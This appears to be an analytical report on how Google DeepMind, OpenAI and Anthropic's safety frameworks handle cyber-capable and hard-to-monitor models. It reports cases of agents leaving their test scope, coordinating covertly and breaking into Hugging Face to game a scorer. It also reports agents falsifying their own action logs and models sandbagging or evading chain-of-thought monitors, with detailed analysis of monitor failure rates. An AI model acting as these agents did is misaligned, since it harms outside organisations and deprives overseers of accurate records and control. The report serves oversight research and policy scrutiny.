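| Cyber level | Cyber uplift level 1, if the model's help to attackers would add to expected harm at severe scale | Critical, if it can do this in many critical systems; otherwise probably High | None |
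| What the cyber level requires while use stays internal | Adequate security for the model's weights, but no safeguards on the model's use | At Critical, safeguards during development and a halt until OpenAI has specified a sufficient standard; at High, security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if the internal deployment is large | Nothing |
| What else could bring in safeguards against the model | The Stealth and Situational Awareness level, or either of the research levels | A finding of long-range autonomy or of an ability to undermine safeguards | The misalignment threshold, if the company relies on the model heavily, gives it extensive access, and finds it moderately capable of autonomy and subterfuge |

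Only OpenAI would have to guard against this model because of its cyber ability alone. Google would have to protect the weights from theft, which would also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. It would have to consider the model's conduct inside the company only if the model also reached the stealth level or a research level. Google might not learn that the model had reached one of these levels, because it promises a full capability assessment only before a model's first external release.

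At Anthropic, whether a model calls for safeguards against itself depends on how engineers use it. If they use it in a closed laboratory to look for bugs in old code, the company does not rely on it heavily and the threshold does not apply. If they let it maintain the servers that train the next model, the company relies on it heavily and has given it extensive access, so whether the threshold applies depends on how capable the model is of autonomy and subterfuge. Its hacking skill is the same in both cases. The advantage of this approach is that it considers the model's opportunity to do harm, but a company can increase a model's access gradually without noticing when it has become extensive.

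All three frameworks are weakest while the developer is still testing the model and no engineer uses it for work, which is also when the developer knows least about it. A test is hardly a high-risk internal deployment in Google's sense. Anthropic's threshold does not apply because nobody relies on the model. OpenAI would have to apply safeguards against misalignment if it had rated the model Critical, but arguably not if it had rated it High, because a test may not count as a "large-scale internal deployment".

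### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's High level became controversial in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, claimed that the model's cyber rating required OpenAI to apply safeguards against misalignment and that the company did not appear to have done so. Nolan (2026) reports the claim and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

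The disputed line is in the table of capability levels in OpenAI's framework. The requirements for a High cyber model include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. The adjacent column describes the danger from a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as limiting when the extra safeguards are required. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that they are necessary only when High cyber ability comes with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the statement was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

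The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI made the duty conditional only on the internal deployment being large-scale, and could easily have added autonomy as a second condition. But the duty's purpose gives OpenAI's reading some support, because the only danger OpenAI describes from a misaligned High model involves a model that can act alone for long periods.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by accepting that the duty applied. It could then have argued in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked the autonomy to cause severe harm, which is one of the five claims in the framework's appendix. It would also have had to state any notable limitations and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, so the two readings may differ less in practice than the argument suggests, mainly in how thoroughly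 OpenAI had to defend that conclusion.

The conclusion needed defending because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) are mixed. In the company's Cyber Range, a simulated network where a model must carry out a whole attack, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model got into the system that collected security alerts and deleted the ones it had set off. But it completed none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it, which had more realistic constraints.

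OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It had no conclusive evidence about the model's autonomy either, but did not take the same precaution there. If it had, the safeguards would have been necessary on either reading.

The cyber safeguards that OpenAI describes in the system card are directed at users and would not restrain a model working for an honest engineer. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, took action against suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity.

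The card also includes results from Apollo Research on tasks in which testers told the model to sabotage another AI model. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of sabotage. It also found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide what it had done.

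The dispute also matters legally, because penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as an example of evading the rules. That is harsher than the evidence supports, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model.

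### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being asked to while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that, to measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

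Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to search the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

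The test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, some discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

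OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, they attacked in order to pass a test. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time soon joined in. They expected the results to help the group cheat, and they tended to help one another.

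The incident is strong evidence for the containment view. The agents had an ordinary motive, and their cyber skill let them turn a badly designed test into a break-in at another company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Safeguards aimed at users would not have prevented the break-in unless OpenAI had treated its own testers as potential attackers.

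But cyber skill does not fully explain the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on Sol. These shares partly reflect how many agents OpenAI ran on each model, so they do not show which model was more likely to attack. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded the research model during training for using tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. A model with equal skill but better training might have given up on the impossible tasks.

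The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to break through an internal service to get them. This case resembles the worked example more closely than ExploitGym does, because engineers often give a model an ordinary job without noticing that a file is missing.

### What OpenAI's monitoring caught

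OpenAI's security tools and staff noticed several signs of trouble before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how significant the agents' communication was |
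| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July |
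| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier |

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but its tools had raised useful alarms before then. On 27 June, staff knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and moving through the network, and they let the test continue. A rule that staff must stop a highly skilled model whenever it leaves its permitted environment might have corrected that judgement, but a better detector would not have.

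Chain-of-thought monitoring might also have helped, but OpenAI had mainly used it on internal coding, not on research tests like this one. The company says the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran an automated reviewer, available to customers of its coding tool, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

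Both estimates are plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimates in hindsight, using the incident that had prompted it to expand its monitoring. Wijk and colleagues did not check them, because they had agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards.

Monitoring that relies on transcripts also requires the transcripts to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had falsified. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and showed no interest in altering their chains of thought.

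OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the monitors use a different record. Whether they do matters a great deal for models with strong cyber skills, because the agents developed their tampering methods within days and shared them.

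The break-in also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reports the new arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (25 July). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that agents that had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI should have applied the safeguards even on its own reading. He and Calvin also thought the research model appeared to have reached Critical, though Johnston acknowledged that the definition left room for argument because it requires exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question about Critical and said it was conducting a thorough review.

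OpenAI could argue that the High rule did not apply because a test is not a deployment. That may be correct, but then the company could run tens of thousands of highly skilled agents without safeguards against misalignment as long as nobody was using them for work. OpenAI's newer monitoring rules largely close this gap in practice, but it remains in the 2025 text.

### Other cases of models leaving their scope

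Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

A model told to attack may assume that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, so these cases are weaker evidence of willingness to break rules than the Hugging Face attack, in which agents recognised that they were out of scope. The cases still show that a model can cause a real intrusion that neither its developer nor its user wants, and the misuse view includes no safeguard against that.

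The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this kind of conduct more systematically. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs (about 8%). It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

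OpenAI's own trap tests gave the opposite ranking, since Sol often attacked the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. The two sets of tests may have offered different temptations, or Astra may have recognised OpenAI's traps. Either way, a developer that based its safeguards on measured inclination would relax them for Astra after one set of tests and tighten them after the other. Astra's cyber ability is much less uncertain, which is a good reason to base safeguards on ability instead.

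The misuse view is still right that a more skilled model is not necessarily more inclined to misbehave. GPT-6 Cyber, despite its Critical rating, reportedly left its scope less often than an earlier model. Results like this could justify giving a skilled model more freedom if tests with different designs confirm them.

### What tests without safeguards can show

Developers switch off safeguards in cyber tests because refusals would hide what the model can do, and they need to know what a criminal who got around those refusals could gain. The tests can also show whether a sandbox holds, as they did by accident in July, because isolation has to work whether or not a classifier is running.

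The July figures cannot show how often a model would misbehave in normal use, so it would be a mistake to quote them as a forecast of what customers will experience. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and the drop was similar with its coding tool.

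The hundredfold drop is less reassuring for large groups of agents. If the same drop had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven might have been enough, since one agent found the credentials that started the attack and another was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. But most agents joined only after others had shown how, so a group of seven might never have formed.

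A test without safeguards may also be closer to a developer's internal use of a model than to a customer's. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often run without the safeguards it uses in its products. It let some ExploitGym agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A company's own researchers may also let a model reason that long on a hard problem. The July results are therefore more relevant than the ChatGPT figures to the model in the worked example, which only employees use.

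Measuring how well a monitor would work takes a separate control evaluation, because a test without safeguards measures only the model's ability. Running both would help the developer avoid confusing a strong model with a weak monitor.

Safeguards that begin only after a high cyber rating come too late for the cyber test itself, because the developer has to remove some of the model's restraints before it knows how skilled the model is. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by extending the extra safeguards to models "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI could apply the same rule at High. A developer would then monitor and isolate a new model based on its expected skill, and relax those safeguards only if the model turned out to be weaker.

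## Can a developer tell when monitoring has stopped being enough?

The developers also disagree about whether anyone can identify in advance the point at which monitoring stops being enough. Version 2.0 of Google's framework defined it as a capability level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, that testers could look for. OpenAI and Anthropic judge each model together with its safeguards, and Google has largely done the same since April 2026. The better approach depends on what a developer can measure.

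### The arithmetic of monitoring

Monitoring is enough when the harm that gets past it stays below the level the developer has decided to accept. A simple product gives the expected number of harmful actions that get past:

missed harmful actions = actions taken × share that are harmful × share of harmful actions the monitor misses

The number of actions depends on how widely people use the model. The share that is harmful depends on the model's tendency to misbehave in that setting. The share of harmful actions that the monitor misses depends on the monitor and on how well the model can hide what it does. The damage from each missed action depends on the model's abilities and access.

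*Illustration 1.* Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, and a model takes 20 of them. If each catch is independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, the monitor misses one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 64%, which is far too high if any one of them could send the model's weights out of the company.

*Illustration 2.* A company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff receive about 1,000 false alerts and nine or ten true ones each day. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working full time, and more than 99% of the actions they check are harmless.

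The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more. It could also let staff check alerts faster, though they might then dismiss a true one. A monitor's catch rate in a test can therefore be much higher than the catch rate of the whole system, including the people who read the alerts.

The 36% in the first illustration assumes that misses are independent. In practice, misses often share a cause, such as a kind of theft that the monitor never detects. In the extreme case, the model's 20 actions are all of the same kind, and the monitor has a 95% chance of catching all of them and a 5% chance of catching none. It still misses one action in 20 on average, but if misses were independent, the chance of catching none would be practically zero. A developer can't tell from the average catch rate whether misses are independent or share a cause.

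Shared causes of failure are especially likely with AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. AI systems also work faster and can produce more than people can realistically review.

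### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape oversight. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. If a model lacks either ability, the developer can argue that it is safe whatever its goals.

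Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an example of each kind of test. In a stealth test, the model handles customer-support tickets under a set of rules. It can work faster by breaking them, but a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations, so the model must understand how the checks work to score well. In a situational awareness test, the model has to write a long answer although its settings allow only short ones. It succeeds if it notices the limit and changes its own settings.

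Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at these tests. The model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness, so Google concluded that it was below Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google did not test separately for Level 2, because a model below the first level must also be below the second. The score therefore does not measure how well a monitor would have worked.

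In February 2026, Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its misalignment and AI research tests, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach a capability level. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi complains that Google gave no details. By autumn, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the newer stealth level.

Barrett and five other reviewers spent about four months of working time on the safety case that Google built on these tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found moderate support for the claim that the model was less stealthy than the best humans on Google's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that this would hold in real use, where the model might have other tools and more accumulated context.

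The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Nobody hid anything in either case. A monitor might easily detect an AI agent doing something similar, but if the alert came after 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target, two-thirds of Knight Capital's 45 minutes would already have passed. A capability limit based on stealth would not cover models that do harm openly and quickly.

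### Measuring the monitor

OpenAI measures how well a monitor can understand what a model has done. Guan and colleagues published its method in December 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses it to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model performs a task, and another acts as the monitor and answers a question about it, which OpenAI checks against a known answer. The questions are of three kinds:

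- Testers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether this influenced the model's answer.
- The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- The model's work has a property that testers can verify, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

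OpenAI varies whether the monitor can read the chain of thought, the actions or both. Its score combines the share of true cases the monitor flags with the share of false cases it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

The score is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that a monitor is good enough. If the score is the product of the two shares, the monitor in the second illustration gets about 0.949. If its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, staff would receive 10,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, but the score would fall only to about 0.941.

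Google DeepMind's simpler method, described in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. By these measures, Google DeepMind found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative.

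Such scores describe how a model reasons by default. Emmons and colleagues warn that the scores do not replace tests of a model that is deliberately evasive. Argon's reasoning, for example, is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to.

### Astra is harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), which had authors from all three developers, described the ability to read a model's reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that this ability had declined substantially for one of its models.

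On the suite by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, sometimes almost empty, and give the monitor less evidence. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but it persisted in some tasks. Monitors that could read everything also generally did worse with Astra. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra, but in one test this was because Astra hid a leak of confidential figures less skilfully than Sol did.

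In these tests, OpenAI did not encourage the model to hide anything. It also measured two abilities that would help a model do so:

| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control over its own chain of thought | Testers tell the model to reason in a certain way, such as only in lower-case letters | For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7% |
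| Reasoning without writing anything down | The UK AI Security Institute has the model answer competition maths problems immediately | Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol |

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the problems a model solves half the time by how long they take a person. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. In the institute's own test of control, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. The institute thinks these abilities could let Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra would succeed.

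OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to misbehave and conceal it, and the results varied widely with the kind of harm. In some tasks, Astra was told to sabotage control systems in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A sensitive monitor that could read everything caught nearly all of these attempts, while OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give a case the top priority, which alerts the security team at once. Much of the difference between the two systems probably comes from the problem in the second illustration, since OpenAI designed the sensitive monitor with little concern for false alarms but has to limit them in a production system.

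Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but few of Astra's. Monitoring the models' actions helps little, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one. OpenAI concludes that if a model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", which in effect means that its current monitoring is not enough for this kind of harm.

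More reassuringly, when OpenAI gave Astra hidden side tasks that were too hard to solve without written reasoning, a monitor with full access detected them every time. OpenAI therefore thinks that evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. But if the institute's estimate is even roughly right, the range of such tasks has grown considerably in one generation.

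In its September overview, OpenAI stressed that it had obtained these findings largely by telling Astra to evade its monitors. The findings therefore mainly show what Astra can do and how well the monitors work, not what Astra tends to do. In one exception, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, and that monitor then caught fewer of the model's attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

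### Can fewer alarms show better behaviour?

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its tests suggested the model was better aligned. The main evidence about ordinary work came from OpenAI's simulation of internal coding, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. These flags cover actions such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Neither model received a flag at OpenAI's higher severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

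Weaker monitoring could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. Such a gap would be surprising if the monitor relied on actions, but OpenAI writes that it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. The simulation is therefore only moderate evidence that Astra behaves better.

In June, METR (2026) had found the opposite pattern reassuring in Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often fairly overtly. Because OpenAI had detected and reported this, METR reasoned that the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. A model that shows fewer signs of misbehaviour provides less of this reassurance, because it is harder for a developer to tell whether the model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

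### Models that recognise tests

Researchers mostly measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, by counting how often the model mentions the possibility in its reasoning. The figures for Astra are higher than for earlier models:

| Setting | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding | 9.6% | Sol, 2.8% |
| Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
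| The same tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | None |

These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. That is a particular concern with Astra, which writes out less of its reasoning.

In one of Apollo's tests, the models labelled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

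A model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. When OpenAI excluded the simulated tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better because it knew it was being tested, though it could have recognised some tests without mentioning them.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When the UK AI Security Institute recorded Astra attacking targets outside its assignment, the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing real is at stake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute is running further experiments on this. It adds that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated,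 so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack real systems.

Propensity also depends on small differences in the instructions. Astra left its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the institute's instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer therefore can't measure the share of harmful runs once and apply it to every deployment.

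### What the frameworks could do with the results

| Measurement | What it measures | Clause it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness tests | Ability | Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level; the capacity for subterfuge in Anthropic's misalignment threshold |
| Monitorability under ordinary conditions | The monitor, when the model is not trying to hide | Google's assessment of how well its safeguards work; the claim about system oversight in OpenAI's appendix |
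| Control over the chain of thought, and reasoning without one | Ability | OpenAI's Undermining Safeguards category; Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities |
| Tests in which the model has instructions to evade | Ability and the monitor together | The higher loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| Simulated deployment and tests of scope | Propensity, as far as the monitor can see it | Google's rule for accepting a model based on its propensities; OpenAI's claim about value alignment |
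| Evaluation awareness | How far to trust the other results, especially on propensity | OpenAI's Sandbagging category |

None of these clauses sets a numerical threshold. Google sets alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels but not for its Tracked Capability Levels, so no particular score on the stealth tests requires Google to look more closely. OpenAI promises in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it does not state the limit.

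### Measuring the limit in advance

A developer that sets a capability limit can test before release whether a model exceeds it, and outsiders can repeat the test. As with cyber tests, a success is better evidence that the model has the capability than a failure is that it lacks it.

When a model fails a test, it may be unable to do the task, hiding that it can, or refusing, or the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability. On one coding benchmark, Sol did not underperform even when OpenAI told it to, and it's unclear from the result alone whether it was unable or unwilling to do so.

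Google used automated checks and read transcripts to look for deliberate underperformance by Gemini 3 Pro. It found none, although the model sometimes noted that it was in an artificial environment. OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that a more capable model could pass such checks while holding back. A failed stealth test is therefore poor evidence about a model near the limit, where the developer most needs it, though it is good evidence about a weak model. Barrett and colleagues argue more broadly that tests of behaviour alone can't justify a high-stakes decision to deploy a model whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

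A capability limit also leaves out much of the arithmetic, because it ignores how many actions a model takes and what it can access.

### Judging case by case

Judging each deployment separately makes it possible to consider all these factors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does this for AI agents working inside AI companies. METR examined whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards, and concluded that they plausibly had all three. It considered in particular whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

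The weakness of this approach is that it sets no fixed point at which the developer must stop. OpenAI's decision to release Astra was defensible on the available evidence, but the alignment tests that supported it also become less reliable when a model reveals less of its reasoning and more often recognises that it is being tested.

The September critique *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year this monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. OpenAI expects that a few more declines of this size would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI has not said how much decline it would accept, so the company and its critics could look at the same results next year and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

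### A limit on missed actions

A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on how many harmful actions its monitor may miss. For example, it might accept one missed action of a given kind per year. If its agents attempt ten a day, or 3,650 a year, the monitor may miss no more than about 0.03% of them. A monitor that catches 95% would fail, because it would miss about 180 a year. The developer could then improve the monitor or use the model less. If it reduced the number of attempts to a hundredth, the monitor could miss up to 2.7%.

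This limit applies to the whole deployment, and managers can still use it to decide when to stop. But it is hard to show that a monitor meets it. If a monitor catches all *n* independent test attacks, a developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below roughly 3 divided by *n*. It takes about 60 successful detections to support a limit of 5%, but about 11,000 to support 0.03%. The attacks must also differ in substance, since 11,000 variations on one idea could all leave the same blind spot untested.

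The rule also applies to rare misbehaviour. Even if the simulation was realistic and the monitor would have noticed every event, finding no flags at the highest severity in 54,218 simulated tasks is still consistent with up to about 55 such events per million tasks. A company whose agents perform millions of tasks would need much stronger evidence if a single event could be catastrophic.

A developer can often show that monitoring is not enough, and can sometimes show that it is enough for moderate or reversible harms. With current methods, testing alone can't show that monitoring is enough for a harm that must never happen. This favours a fixed limit for such harms, because case-by-case judgement would rely on evidence that nobody can yet collect.

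### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve much of the ambiguity of a failed stealth test by training a copy of the model to do as well as it can on similar tasks. If training hardly changed the score, the model more likely failed because it lacked the ability. A large increase would show that the original test had understated what the model could do.

Developers could also check whether test results predict what monitors miss in real use. They would take a random sample of the actions a monitor had cleared and have people, or a very different monitor, examine them closely. If the actual miss rate stayed near the predicted one for several models, a numerical limit would be credible. If it varied unpredictably between deployments, that would support judging each case separately. The sample would need to be large, because serious misbehaviour is rare.

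Results from more models would show whether any ability reliably predicts that monitoring is about to fail. Astra's control over its chain of thought rose steeply. Monitors with full access still caught nearly all visible sabotage, but detection of deliberate underperformance largely failed. If later models repeat this pattern, a developer could set a capability limit for some harms but not for others.

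Such a record would be more useful if all developers measured the same things. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. The experts were more worried that competitors would take the design so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

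## What a developer must do once monitoring is not enough

Suppose a developer tests its monitor against a new model, and the monitor misses one in three deliberate attacks. The developer could stop work on the model, confine it so tightly that a missed attack does little damage, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, or wait until its rivals accept the same rule. The three frameworks largely leave this choice to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed work several times in 2026, though in most cases no clause required it.

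### What each framework requires

Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a governance body that found the remaining risk unacceptable could block release and high-risk internal use, but Google could keep developing the model.

OpenAI's obligations when monitoring misses attacks depend on how the model rates in a tracked category such as cybersecurity. If the model is rated Critical, OpenAI would have to decide during development whether its other safeguards made up for the missed attacks. If it is rated High, OpenAI would have to decide this before deployment. If it is rated below High, OpenAI would have no obligation.

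Anthropic would have to describe the weakness in a Risk Report and explain why the benefits of its models justified the risk. The weakness alone would not oblige it to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where none of its commitments applies. Anthropic added this assurance in April, about five weeks after dropping its earlier promise to pause.

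None of the three frameworks requires a developer to halt because a monitor has failed. OpenAI must halt development when a model reaches the Critical level in a tracked category, until it has specified sufficient safeguards. Anthropic may have to delay in two competitive situations.

### The clauses about competitors

All three developers also reserve some right to take their rivals into account:

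| | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals matter | When Google judges whether a model's risk is acceptable | When another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | When Anthropic decides whether it must delay, or argues that its models add little to the risk others already impose |
| What the developer may do | Count in a model's favour that less protected models already offer attackers the same help | Adjust its own requirements | Go ahead although the risk from the industry as a whole is high |
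| What it must do first | Have its governance body accept the remaining risk | Announce the change, and confirm that overall risk does not rise meaningfully | Get the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role in the decision |

When Anthropic relies on such a comparison, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the world gains if the company continues, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

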